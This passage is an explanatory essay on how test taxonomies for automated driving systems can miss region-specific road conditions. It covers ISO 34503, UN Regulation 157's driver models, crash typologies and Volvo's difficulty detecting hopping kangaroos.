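# Regional gaps in driving-test taxonomies: animals, road cultures and infrastructure

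## How driving-test taxonomies are built, and from whose roads

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task for sustained periods, including steering, braking and watching the traffic. With driver assistance, such as a lane-keeping aid or an emergency brake, the driver stays responsible throughout. Before an ADS carries the public, its developer and in many countries an authority need evidence that it drives safely, and road driving alone is a slow way to get it. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), an industry guideline, cites an estimate that it would take about 11 billion miles of driving to demonstrate safety with 95% confidence, with similar driving needed again whenever the system changes.

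Engineers therefore draw up a taxonomy, an ordered list of the categories and attributes that describe driving conditions (road types, weather, road users, manoeuvres), and test in simulated or staged situations that the list can describe. Many of the influential lists were based on European and American roads, and some on Japanese ones. Some other roads have kangaroos, traffic that ignores lanes, or no lane markings. A regional gap is a safety-relevant feature of a region's roads that a taxonomy omits, gives the wrong range or frequency, or describes in terms that do not apply there. How such a gap could arise depends mostly on how people make the lists.

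### One cut-in and the words for it

An automated vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway when a slower car in the next lane moves over in front of it. Traffic engineers call this a cut-in.

A scenario is a described stretch of traffic, with its road, road users, conditions and events, that someone can simulate or stage as a test. To turn the cut-in into scenarios, a tester chooses which attributes to vary, in this example the speed of the automated vehicle, the gap in metres when the other car starts to move over, and the rainfall. Each varied attribute is a test dimension and needs a range. Speeds from 60 to 120 km/h in steps of 10, gaps from 10 to 60 m in steps of 5, and four levels of rain give 7 × 11 × 4 = 308 combinations. The tester needn't run them all, and chooses perhaps forty for the test catalogue, which covers only part of what the taxonomy can describe.

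Scenarios can also be chosen automatically by falsification, which searches the test dimensions for a scenario in which the system fails. The program simulates one combination of values, records how close the two cars came, tries a slightly smaller gap or heavier rain, continues in whichever direction the margin shrinks, and stops when it finds a crash or runs out of computing time. This is usually a much better use of a simulator than working through a grid. But the search covers only the dimensions and ranges it is given. If the range of gaps starts at 10 m, the program will never try 6 m, and if there is no dimension for animals, it will never include a cow on the road.

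The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which, according to its maker, the ADS is designed to work. For the car in the example, it might be motorways, at up to 120 km/h, in no more than light rain. Under *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 34503:2023, a maker who writes just "rainfall" includes every listed intensity, so the ODD of a system that copes only with rain below 2.5 mm an hour must state that limit. The draft also distinguishes the ODD from the conditions a vehicle may meet where it is deployed, and acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition will cover all of those.

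### Six layers and three branches

Two schemes for dividing the road environment are common in this field. One is the six-layer model from German research, which Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) extended from motorways to towns in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. The other is ISO 34503, which has three top-level branches: scenery elements (things that don't move), environmental conditions (weather, other atmospheric conditions and, somewhat oddly, connectivity) and dynamic elements (things that move). The two schemes match fairly well.

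| Layer in the German model | Examples | Nearest ISO branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance objects | lanes, markings, permanent signs | scenery |
| 2. Roadside structures | buildings, vegetation, guardrails | scenery |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | roadwork signs, covered markings | scenery |
| 4. Dynamic objects | vehicles, pedestrians, animals | dynamic elements |
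| 5. Environmental conditions | light, precipitation, wind | environmental conditions |
| 6. Digital information | messages between vehicles, mobile coverage | environmental conditions (connectivity) |

Most of this model isn't especially German. Layer 4 can include a camel as well as a car, and Scholtes and colleagues call their examples incomplete. They also want the model to describe only what is physically observable, without norms or expectations of how road users will behave. Layer 1 is tied more closely to Germany. There they take the meaning of signs, lights and markings from the German Road Traffic Act and the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, and treat it as needing no further explanation. That assumption is fair in Aachen, where several of them work, but weaker on roads where drivers interpret the same markings differently or where there are no markings.

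Animals are a good test of how much a scheme of this sort really commits its users to. The German model names them, as a single entry with no species. In ISO 34503 an animal on the carriageway belongs to the third branch, since ISO defines dynamic elements as "all movable objects and actors". Under that heading the draft has two clauses, one on the subject vehicle and one on traffic agents, and it defines a traffic agent as "anyone who uses a road including sidewalk and other adjacent spaces". That wording suits a person better than a cow. The definitions leave open whether animals have an entry of their own among the traffic agents, so they cannot support a claim that the international standard omits animals. (Users may in any case add attributes that they find missing, and the draft has an annex of regional examples, for Canada and the United States.)

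The entries matter because testers measure completeness against them. ISO requires comparing the test scenarios with the ODD definition to see how much of the test space the scenarios cover. An attribute missing from the list cannot lower that figure, so a programme can reach full coverage and still leave out something that local drivers meet every week.

### From crash files to categories

Analysts fill the branches of a taxonomy from crash files, recorded traffic and expert judgement. They keep the events that are frequent or severe and turn the observed values into the ranges that testers use. The American lists show most clearly how events are selected.

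*Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorts crashes into 37 scenarios by what the vehicles were doing just before impact. It uses 2004 data from a US government database that represents police-reported crashes across the country, and covers the roughly 5.9 million that involved at least one car, van, sports utility vehicle or light pickup. Number 26 is "lead vehicle stopped", numbers 9 and 10 are animal crashes (with and without a prior manoeuvre by the vehicle), and number 37 is "other", a residual category for crashes that fit none of the named scenarios. The 36 named scenarios account for about 99.4% of the crashes, which leaves about 36,000 in "other".

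They ranked the scenarios by frequency, economic cost and years of healthy life lost, and the order changes with the measure. Running into a stopped vehicle ranks first by frequency, with 975,000 crashes, but third by years lost. Two vehicles meeting from opposite directions, with neither making a manoeuvre, is fourth by years lost but not among the five most frequent scenarios. European work has used severity in a similar way. In *Analysis of accident data for test scenario definition in the ASSESS project*, Fagerlind, Heinig and colleagues first defined "casualty relevant accident scenarios" to develop tests for pre-crash sensing systems.

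The 2007 list had two American predecessors, and Najm and colleagues describe how both were built. General Motors made the older one from the 1991 edition of the same national database and from samples of police reports in Michigan and North Carolina. GM started with 100 crash types, each about 1% of the crash problem, and merged similar ones until 44 were left. Each type came with a short story. In the one for "struck animal", a man driving home after dark in November hits a deer on a two-lane country road.

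The US Department of Transportation built the other predecessor from codes in its crash databases and left out some infrequent types, such as vehicle failures and evasive actions. Najm and colleagues restored them. So real lists do omit infrequent events, but a later edition can restore them if the crash databases still contain them.

A police crash database may not contain every kind of event. Police forms have a fixed set of codes, and events without a code are hard to count afterwards. Najm and colleagues mention that their database had no code for one of GM's crash types, in which the driver's foot misses the brake pedal. They also left out crashes that nobody reported to the police. Events can therefore be lost before an analyst decides whether they are frequent enough to keep.

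### The cut-off, with invented numbers

Suppose country A records 1,000,000 crashes a year and country B records 100,000. One kind of crash, say a car hitting an unlit animal-drawn cart at night, makes up 0.1% of the crashes in A (1,000) and 8% of those in B (8,000).

Analysts in A build a list of every event that accounts for at least 1% of crashes. The cart accounts for only 0.1%, so they leave it out. This is reasonable for A, because the test budget is finite and many other kinds of crash are more common. But if an authority in B adopts the list, an ADS can pass every scenario on it even though 8% of crashes in B are of a kind the tests leave out.

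With these numbers, pooling the two countries' files still leaves cart crashes below the cut-off. They make up 9,000 of the 1,100,000 crashes in the combined file, or about 0.8%, because the larger file outweighs the smaller one. To keep cart crashes, the analysts would have to apply the cut-off to each country separately or lower it considerably.

Ranking by harm can keep the cart on the list even in A. If a cart crash does twenty times the harm of an average crash, cart crashes account for about 2% of the harm in A, which clears a 1% cut-off. The choice of measure therefore matters as much as the choice of country, and a list that uses several measures, like the American one, is less prone to the problem.

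The 8% also doesn't predict how an ADS would perform, because crash files record the failures of human drivers. The example shows only that the cart goes untested. An ADS with good night sensors might see the cart long before a person would, and it might fail at something people handle so easily that it rarely appears in crash files.

### From recorded traffic to ranges

Each event on the list also needs numerical values, such as speeds and distances, which usually come from observing ordinary traffic. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association sets out the procedure for cut-ins on Japanese controlled-access highways. Probe vehicles and fixed cameras record the traffic. For each cut-in, analysts note the speeds of both vehicles, the distance between them and how fast the other vehicle moved sideways. They then estimate how probable each combination of values is. Combinations above a probability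 threshold count as "reasonably foreseeable", and the tests have to include them. The threshold is a judgement, which the association links to considerations such as social acceptability.

The extraction step also filters events. It counts an event as a cut-in only if the other vehicle is slower than the measuring vehicle, is within 100 m of it with no other vehicle between them, and moves from the adjacent lane into the measuring vehicle's lane in one continuous sideways movement. This definition is sensible for an expressway, but it excludes a motorcycle that rides along the line between two lanes and a van that edges half across and stays there. Such events would be missing from the statistics however common they were.

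Japanese rules set some of the other ranges. Even a saloon car becomes hard to control at a wind speed of about 20 m/s, but Japanese highways restrict speed once the wind exceeds roughly 10 m/s, so the framework takes 10 m/s as the boundary for driving at 100 km/h. The corresponding figure for rain is about 20 mm an hour. For potholes and steps in the road, the framework uses road administrators' repair targets and assumes that an ordinary driver can cope with a road that meets them. The association presents the wind and rain limits as limits for Japan. Applying these ranges in a country that doesn't lower speed limits in high winds or fill potholes would bring in assumptions about road administration that don't hold there.

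Experts can work out some of the material by reasoning, without recordings or crash data. To find where a large vehicle could hide another one, the association's framework numbers the positions around the automated vehicle and checks each one. A large vehicle directly ahead can hide nine positions, counting both straight roads and bends. The framework keeps five of them for testing because the rest lead to situations that are no more critical. This method assumes that vehicles sit in lanes, one beside or behind another.

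*Comparison of Japanese and German data for internationally harmonized automated driving safety* (2022), a survey report in the Japan Automobile Research Institute's journal, compared cut-ins that measurement vehicles had recorded on expressways in Germany and Japan. The ranges differed for both the relative speed and the distance between the vehicles, even though both countries are rich and have well-marked expressways and large car industries. Most other pairs of countries would probably differ more, though this comparison cannot show how much more.

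### The numbers behind UN Regulation 157

Once ranges and thresholds are part of a regulation, they determine what a manufacturer may sell. UN Regulation 157, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), was adopted in 2021 and covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on motorways. It names three critical scenarios: a cut-in, a cut-out (the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals something slower or stationary) and a sudden deceleration by the car ahead. The automated vehicle has to avoid the collisions that a "competent and careful" human driver could avoid. The regulation includes two mathematical models of such a driver to determine which collisions those are.

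In a cut-in, the first model's driver does not react until the other car has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before the brakes begin to act, and brakes only if the cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, which is a hard stop. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 19 m in the first 1.15 seconds. If the model driver crashes in the simulation, the scenario counts as unpreventable. If not, the automated vehicle has to avoid a crash too. Adding a few tenths of a second to the reaction time would change some scenarios from preventable to unpreventable.

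The second model brakes in proportion to the risk, gently at first and then at up to 6 m/s², and it assumes the other vehicle can brake at no more than 7 m/s².

The annex that contains these figures names no country, and the regulation does not state which drivers produced the 0.4 and 0.75 seconds. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, point out that the regulation gives neither sources nor reasons for the values in the first model. They trace that model to the Japanese manufacturers' association, and the second to work by Mattas and colleagues, which the European Commission's research centre records as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. The documented origins are therefore Japanese industry and a European institution. The only earlier assessment of the two models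 that Olleja and colleagues could find used highD, which consists of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways.

Olleja and colleagues then tested the models on American driving. They took 38 near-crashes from a large US study in which volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. In each one, a car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking from the record and let each model drive instead. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three of the 38 cases, while the second braked much earlier than the drivers had.

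The study by Olleja and colleagues shows that two models with the same legal standing can differ considerably in their predictions of what a careful driver would do, and that nobody had checked them against near-crashes before they went into the regulation. It doesn't show that Japanese reflexes fail on American roads. The sample consists of near-crashes, so every driver in it had avoided a crash, and a model of an average careful driver might well do worse than that group on any continent. The cases also came from an earlier study's selection, which had left out those where the driver reacted by steering instead of braking.

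### Is "built in one country" accurate?

The American typology is national. Najm and colleagues worked at a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, used US crash data, and wanted statistics that represent the United States. They never offered the list as a description of anywhere else. German institutes and companies developed the six-layer model with funding from a German federal ministry. Its interpretation of signs is also national, but its structure is much less so.

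The Japanese framework is harder to tie to one country's roads. It is a national industry's document, but one of its stated purposes is to support international standards and regulations. It checks the coverage of its traffic scenarios against crash data from the German In-Depth Accident Study, the American typology and Japan's own accident institute. The revision history lists the Japanese crash data as an addition of January 2023. These sources span three countries, although all three are wealthy and highly motorised.

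ISO 34503 and Regulation 157 are international, not the products of one country. An ISO subcommittee on vehicle dynamics and the testing of driving automation prepared ISO 34503. The German standards institute DIN served as its secretariat, but that doesn't make the contents German. ISO's rules give every national member body with an interest in the subject the right to a seat on the committee, though the draft does not list who took part.

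Regulation 157 is more accurately described as an international rule with evidence from a few places. Its approval form lists 56 countries, including Germany, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Thailand, Nigeria and Pakistan, but not India or the United States. For each country, the authority records whether the manufacturer has declared that the system was assessed against local traffic rules. UNECE thus provides for differences in traffic law, but much less for differences in traffic itself. Testers may add parameters such as road friction, curvature or lighting, but the regulation uses the same figure for normal wandering within a lane, 0.375 m, for Nigeria and Germany.

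## What counts as a regional gap in a taxonomy

UN Regulation 157 uses 0.375 m for normal wandering within a lane. This may be too small for a Nigerian motorway, but filming traffic from a bridge could show whether it is, and a better number would fix the problem. A village road without lanes needs more than a better number, because there is no lane centre from which to measure wandering.

### A taxonomy as a function

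It helps to treat a taxonomy as a function in the mathematical sense. Its input is a real situation on a road, and its output is a list of values, one for each dimension:

T(s) = (v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

A taxonomy describes a situation by giving each dimension one of the values it allows. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) defines this formally as an "interpretation", which assigns each attribute one of its possible values at a given time and place. Its smallest example has two attributes, the road type (motorway, regional or rural) and whether a pedestrian is present (true or false). A motorway with no pedestrian is (motorway, false), and the whole domain is the set of all 3 × 2 = 6 such pairs.

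A taxonomy can give two different situations the same description. This is usually desirable, because a tester doesn't want separate entries for a red van and a blue one. It becomes a problem when one situation is safe and the other dangerous, because a pass in the safe one is then recorded as a pass in both.

Shakeri also objects to the name "ODD taxonomy" in standards such as ISO 34503. An ODD belongs to one system, whereas the attributes describe the roads that any system might meet. So a manufacturer that says its vehicle does not operate around animals has limited that vehicle's ODD, which is not a gap in the taxonomy. But if the taxonomy has no term for animals, it is harder to state that limit or to test for animals.

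### Four kinds of gap

The simplest kind of regional gap is a **missing value**, where the taxonomy has the relevant dimension but no value in it for something found on the road. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) has a setting for "all types of potential road users", which it lists as automated and non-automated vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. A buffalo is none of these, so a tester who meets one has to leave it out or put it in a residual category such as "other", alongside unrelated things such as runaway wheels.

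A taxonomy has a **wrong range or frequency** when it includes the right dimension but gives the wrong numbers for it. The Japanese wind limit of 10 m/s would be an example in a country that doesn't restrict speed in high winds. Some scales avoid the problem by having no upper limit. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) suggests rainfall bands, the highest of which, "cloudburst", covers anything above 100 mm an hour, including the heaviest monsoon rain. (The British Standards Institution, BSI, issued this specification, which informed ISO 34503. BSI has since replaced it with the guide *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023* (2025).) Frequencies can be wrong only in a list that uses them, for example to decide which events to keep, and a bare list of road users does not.

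A **missing dimension** is harder to notice, because every box on the form has a sensible entry. If a list records an animal's type and position but not how it moves, an animal that walks and one that leaps, such as a kangaroo, get the same description. An **inapplicable dimension** has no meaningful value on the road in question. Khastgir includes the ODD of the Capri project, an off-road trial in shared space in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. All ten rows about lanes are marked "Not applicable". Those entries are accurate, but there is no row for whatever organises movement in the park instead of lanes.

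This differs from "no lane marking", which ISO lists as a value alongside clear, blurred and temporary markings. That value applies to a road with unmarked lanes but not to a park path, which has no lanes.

A **false link** is an assumption that ties dimensions together. For example, "whatever is on the road touches the ground" ties an object's position on the road to its height, and it is false of any animal in mid-leap. Definitions can create such links. Khastgir and ISO both define motorways as roads closed to pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles, which is fine for a legal category. But a scenario generator that treats the definition as a fact about traffic will delete (motorway, true) from Shakeri's six pairs. That pair badly needs testing in a country where people walk across motorways.

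Someone who knows the local roads can tell these gaps apart by trying to describe a real situation with the list and noting where the description goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Gap | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question makes sense, but the only answer is "other" or nothing | missing value | add a name |
| The answer has a name or a scale, but local measurements lie outside the range or occur much more often than the list assumes | wrong range or frequency | measure locally |
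| Every answer is correct, yet a safe and a dangerous situation come out the same; or a question has no meaning on this road | missing or inapplicable dimension | add a dimension, or find a question that does have a meaning there |
| Each answer is correct alone, but the generator rejects the combination, or computes one answer wrongly from another | false link | drop the assumption |

The boundaries depend partly on how the list is laid out, since one can always avoid a new dimension by splitting a value, such as "animal" into "walking animal" and "leaping animal". As a rough guide, an addition deserves its own dimension if it combines with existing values instead of replacing one. "Leaping" qualifies because it combines with any species, while "buffalo" just replaces "other".

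### Four places where a fault can lie

A gap in the taxonomy is only one possible reason an automated vehicle hits something. The taxonomy may have an adequate entry that the testers never selected for the test catalogue. The training data, the recorded examples from which the software learned, may contain too few cases. Or the system's own method, such as a rule for estimating distance, may be flawed, in which case more tests would reveal the flaw but not fix it.

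Investigators can check these places separately. They can search the taxonomy for an entry, search the catalogue for a test that uses it, and count the examples in the training data. Testing the method takes more work because they have to show the system the situation under controlled conditions, ideally after training it on plenty of examples, and see whether it still fails.

A failure in the taxonomy, the catalogue, the training images or the car's driving doesn't prove a gap in the others. A car can fail on an animal that the taxonomy names, the catalogue includes and the training images show thousands of times, because its radar software merges a group of animals into one slow object. It can also stop for an animal that is missing from all three, because it brakes for any large obstacle. A catch-all label in an image dataset doesn't show that a test taxonomy lacks a name for the animal,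 since the two lists may have different authors and purposes.

A vehicle and the simulator used to test it can still share a fault. Suppose the vehicle's distance estimate and the simulator both rest on the assumption that animals touch the ground. The simulator then produces only animals that touch the ground, so the vehicle passes. This is worse than a fault in the vehicle alone, which a good simulator would expose.

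### A herd of buffalo at dusk

Together, Khastgir's British list and ISO's taxonomy can describe a herd of buffalo on an unmarked country road at dusk. Khastgir's list includes minor road, edge "none", low ambient light, agent type "animals" and a high density of agents, and ISO's taxonomy includes "no lane marking".

Nothing here falls into a residual category, so no value is missing, although "animals" is a coarse value with no subdivisions. The range for low ambient light isn't wrong either. It runs from 1 to 2,000 lux, which easily includes dusk, but it also groups the last minutes of twilight with a gloomy afternoon.

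The list has no dimension for relations between animals. Two buffalo may stand on the same verge, or a calf may stand on one verge with its mother on the other. The animals, their number and the light are the same in both cases, but a local driver would slow down much more in the second, since the calf may run across to its mother.

Whether lane position is inapplicable depends on the road. It can still apply on a wide unmarked road, where drivers may keep to two streams, but not on a single track, which has no separate lanes. The simulator would create a false link between moving after sunset and having a lamp or reflector if it gave one to everything that moves then, which might be reasonable for vehicles but not for buffalo.

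Suppose an automated vehicle hits one of the herd. The taxonomy can describe the scene, at least coarsely, so the crash alone doesn't show a gap in it. Investigators would then check the catalogue, where a coverage figure can mislead them. For example, four kinds of lane marking, three levels of light and five types of road user give 60 combinations. Five well-chosen tests can include every value at least once, which gives 100% coverage if each value is counted separately. The other 55 combinations remain untested, and they may well include animals on an unmarked road at dusk.

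*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a more thorough procedure. It crosses the attributes of the German six-layer model with 21 driving behaviours, generates families of scenarios with pass and fail criteria, and uses these as evidence of coverage. This should help with neglected combinations, but it can't supply a missing dimension because it combines only what is already in the layers and the 21 behaviours.

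Even if the catalogue included the scene, the training data might consist only of cattle in daylight. If the data were good too, the method might be at fault. For example, the camera may have detected every buffalo while the planning software predicted that they would clear the road as pedestrians would. The crash would be evidence of a gap in the taxonomy only if investigators established that it depended on something like the calf and its mother.

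### Ten thousand walking animals

A dimension missing from the taxonomy severely limits falsification. Suppose every animal in a simulator walks, and an ADS completes 10,000 random encounters with them without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 encounters with walking animals of the kind simulated.

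The runs provide no direct information about the failure rate for animals that leap. That rate could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

More runs with walking animals barely lower the limit on the overall failure rate. Suppose one in five animals that vehicles meet in the region leaps (an invented figure). The overall failure rate is then 0.8 times the rate for walking animals plus 0.2 times the rate for leaping ones, which is untested and could be as high as 1. After 10,000 clean runs with walking animals, the overall rate could be at most 0.8 × 0.0003 + 0.2 × 1, or 20.024%. After 100,000 clean runs, the limit is 20.0024%. Ten times as much computing lowers it by only about 0.02 percentage points, so a handful of runs with leaping animals would have been more useful. This arithmetic applies to random runs. Falsification searches for failures deliberately, but even a better search is limited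 to the dimensions it is given.

Tests with walking animals may give indirect information about leaping ones. If engineers know that the system brakes for any object above a certain size, however it moves, success with walking animals is some reason to expect success with leaping ones. But that reason depends on knowing how the system works, which the 10,000 runs don't show. If the system instead relies on the animal's feet being on the road, the inference fails for leaping animals.

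Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, use a common division of scenarios into known or unknown and safe or unsafe. Testers want the unknown unsafe group to be small. A search can shrink it by finding unsafe combinations of familiar values, such as a short gap between vehicles in heavy rain, but it can't add a dimension the taxonomy lacks. Weber and colleagues compare expert-defined scenarios with those that software extracts from data, and suggest that data may give better coverage while experts may be better at identifying very rare cases. For regional gaps, the experts should presumably include people who drive in the region, because what is very rare around Rüsselsheim, where two of the three researchers work, may be common elsewhere.

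### Does every omission count?

Any finite list leaves things out, so an omission alone doesn't count as a regional gap. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of how classifications work in practice, Bowker and Star (1999) say an ideal system has consistent principles, categories that don't overlap, and complete coverage. They examined classifications of diseases, nursing work, and race under apartheid. No working system they studied meets all three requirements, and they doubt that any could.

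Star traces her interest in residual categories, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", to her childhood in Rhode Island. Children there asked every newcomer "what are you?" and expected some mixture of Italian, French and Portuguese. When she said she was half Jewish, a quarter Scottish and a quarter English, some asked whether that meant she wasn't Catholic.

Bowker and Star give practical reasons why lists stay incomplete. People may acknowledge an anomaly but find it too difficult, politically or bureaucratically, to add. The International Classification of Diseases includes only statistically significant diseases, much as a crash list with a frequency cut-off includes only the more common types of crash. According to Bowker and Star, by 1948 it divided deaths caused by animals into venomous and non-venomous, with separate categories only for dogs and rats, so nobody could use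 its statistics to find out how many people buffalo had killed.

They urge designers to keep exploring what "other" categories hide. This suggests an easy check for road testing. In the American crash typology, about 0.6% of crashes fall under "other". If analysts sorted another country's crashes with the same list and 15% ended up in "other", they would have good reason to read those files. The check finds only missing values, because a missing dimension doesn't add crashes to "other".

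The same book supports an objection to the idea of a regional gap. Bowker and Star argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another, and they call this "inescapable". If so, an American list can't be faulted just for omitting buffalo, since every list leaves things out. An omission is a fault only if the list needs the missing item for its purpose. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* deliberately keeps its categories to the minimum it needs for comparing systems and their uses, and animals may add nothing to that comparison. Shakeri similarly observes that the type of asphalt may be relevant in one standard and too fine a detail in another.

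The objection is right. Safety testing is meant to support a claim that a system drives safely in a named place, whose conditions ISO calls the target operational domain. Once someone has named the place, much of the dispute becomes factual: whether there are buffalo on its roads, how often vehicles meet them, and whether meeting one changes what a safe vehicle has to do. Testers can leave out meteorites because they are so rare, and the colour of the buffalo because it doesn't affect the driving. They still have to judge how rare or harmless something must be before they can ignore it.

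Whether a list has a regional gap depends on the place and the claim being made. The same list can be adequate for the United States but have a gap in Gujarat, even if its compilers made no mistake.

Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an ODD that omits an attribute permits all values of that attribute. The Capri project's ODD allows "animals" without further detail, which in a London park presumably means dogs and birds. In an ODD for a road in Gujarat, the same word includes buffalo, so the system is claimed to handle more, even though the tests may not have changed. A stricter rule could exclude whatever the specification omits, but the vehicle would then have to recognise and stop for things that the list has no word for.

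## Animals: why a system developed on moose had trouble with kangaroos

In an Australian operational design domain, "animals" includes kangaroos, which hop, unlike most large road animals. In 2017, it became well known that a Volvo system developed on moose by engineers in Sweden had difficulty with kangaroos. The case is a less clear example of a regional gap than it looks, partly because Volvo had expected the problem.

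### From moose to kangaroos

Drivers in Sweden hit moose about 20 times a day, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). A moose has long legs and a heavy body at about the height of a windscreen, so these crashes can be severe even in a solid car. Swedish engineers were concerned about moose crashes long before they worked on automated driving. A test in which a car swerves suddenly around an obstacle is popularly called the "moose test", and Swedish researchers have built a moose dummy for crash tests. *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks* (Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi, 2018) describes an early infrared detection system whose developers used an Icelandic horse with a rider to imitate the heat of a moose.

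Around 2013 Volvo was developing a system that would warn drivers of animals or brake for them. In CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, Volvo's senior safety engineer Martin Magnusson said the first version would concentrate on moose and cows, because hitting those caused the worst injuries, and leave kangaroos for later. He thought it better to release an incomplete system than to delay it.

Magnusson also foresaw the difficulty with hopping. He said that pedestrians stay on the ground, whereas the software that analyses the camera's pictures would have to allow for kangaroos jumping. Volvo trained its system to recognise particular kinds of animal, since braking for anything that might be an animal would have made cars stop for plastic bags. Magnusson therefore wanted recordings of kangaroos in their natural surroundings.

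In 2015 a Volvo team went to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve near Canberra to film kangaroos beside the road. Volvo Cars said that the research concerned highway speeds, and that kangaroos were smaller and faster than the moose, reindeer and cows it had studied in Sweden. A radar in the car's grille scanned for moving objects, and a camera in the windscreen helped work out where they were going.

The ABC reported on 24 June 2017 that Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos after 18 months of study. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told the ABC that a kangaroo in the air "actually looks like it's further away, then it lands and it looks closer". He added that a kangaroo has a different shape when it sits, stands or moves, a remark also quoted by Matthews (2017). Moscaritolo reported that Volvo was confident it could solve the problem and did not expect it to delay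 autonomous cars in Australia.

The usual explanation is that the cars used the ground as a reference point for distance. Matthews says this in her own words after quoting Pickett, while Carlist.my's *Kangaroos Confuse Volvo's Animal Detection Software* presents almost the same sentence as a direct quotation from him. Pickett may well have told the ABC's reporter something similar, but the sentence is probably a paraphrase. The Drive's *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* adds that moose stay fairly level with the road, so testing on them hid the weakness, though this is a journalist's sensible guess rather than a finding that Volvo published.

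Many headlines also called the cars self-driving. Matthews identifies the system as Large Animal Detection, a driver-assistance feature in two production cars, the 2017 S90 and XC90. Volvo had said in 2015 that the technology was "not designed to take responsibility away from drivers". Just Auto's *Saving Skippy*, however, refers to autonomous XC90 prototypes that Volvo was testing around Canberra. Both accounts could be right, as a prototype can carry the same sensors as a production car. The difference matters because a driver can still brake when driver assistance misses a kangaroo, but an ADS has no such backup.

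### What a leap could do to a distance estimate

A single camera doesn't measure distance directly. Software can calculate it from the point where an object meets the road, because on a flat road that point is higher in the picture for objects farther away. Suppose the camera is at height h and sees an animal's feet at an angle θ below the horizontal. If the feet are on the ground, the distance is

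D = h / tan θ

Now suppose that the animal is in mid-leap at a true distance Z, with its feet at height d. Then tan θ = (h − d)/Z, and software that still treats the feet as touching the ground will calculate

D = Z × h/(h − d)

If the camera is 1.3 m above the road and the animal's feet are at 0.5 m, the software overestimates the distance by a factor of 1.3/0.8, or 1.625, so an animal 40 m away appears to be 65 m away. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the car will cover the true distance in 1.4 seconds, but the software calculates 2.3 seconds. A system that starts to brake when the time to collision drops below 2 seconds will not brake yet.

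| Height of the feet | Calculated distance (true distance 40 m) | Calculated time to collision at 100 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 40 m | 1.4 s |
| 0.1 m | 43 m | 1.6 s |
| 0.25 m | 50 m | 1.8 s |
| 0.5 m | 65 m | 2.3 s |
| 0.8 m | 104 m | 3.7 s |

A running moose may also leave the ground briefly, but a clearance of 10 cm adds only about 8% to the estimated distance. A method could therefore work well enough on moose but fail badly on kangaroos.

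The change in the error during the hop could be as troublesome as its size. An animal whose feet rise 0.5 m takes about 0.32 seconds to go up and the same to come down. If it crosses the road at right angles, takes off when the car is 49 m away, reaches the top of its leap at 40 m and lands at 31 m, the calculated distances at those three points are 49, 65 and 31 m. The animal seems to retreat by 16 m and then approach at about 380 km/h, which software might reject as a measurement error. This closely matches Pickett's description.

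Software can also estimate distance from size, since an object of known height looks smaller when it is farther away. Suppose the software expects a kangaroo to be 1.5 m tall, but the animal leans forward as it hops and its outline is only 1 m high. At 40 m it will seem to be 60 m away, then closer again when it straightens up. Pickett's remark about changing shapes fits this explanation at least as well as the one based on the ground.

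Both calculations are illustrations. Volvo published no such analysis, and its system also had radar, which measures range directly by timing an echo and so doesn't depend on where the animal's feet are. The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) describes a camera that matched shapes against a database of animals and a radar that measured the distance. With that setup, recognising the kangaroo at all may have been a bigger problem than measuring its distance. A camera error could still cause trouble if the software had to match the two sensors' results, because it might treat a radar echo at 40 m and a camera object at 65 m as two separate things.

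The effect of a short delay can be estimated by assuming that the animal, at the top of its leap 40 m away, lands in the car's path and stays there. The car brakes at 0.774 g, the rate for a hard stop in UN Regulation 157, and for simplicity reaches full braking at once. Volvo gave its computer's reaction time as 0.05 seconds and a person's as about 1.2 seconds.

- If the computer reacts immediately, the car hits the kangaroo at about 49 km/h.
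- If it reacts only once the animal has landed, the car hits it at about 64 km/h.
- If a person has to react, the car hits it at about 93 km/h.

The distance error makes the crash worse, but on these numbers the delayed system still does much better than the person. A system that never identifies the kangaroo would hit it at 100 km/h. Recognition is therefore the more important problem, and the one later research took up.

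### Training a detector on simulated kangaroos

Saleh and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia had too few labelled pictures of kangaroos in traffic to train a detector, so they made synthetic ones. They used motion capture to record kangaroos standing, walking and hopping, and transferred the movements to a three-dimensional model. They placed the model in four simulated highway scenes with vehicles, trees and electricity poles, and focused mainly on hopping. In some sequences the animal stood at the roadside or behind a tree and then suddenly crossed.

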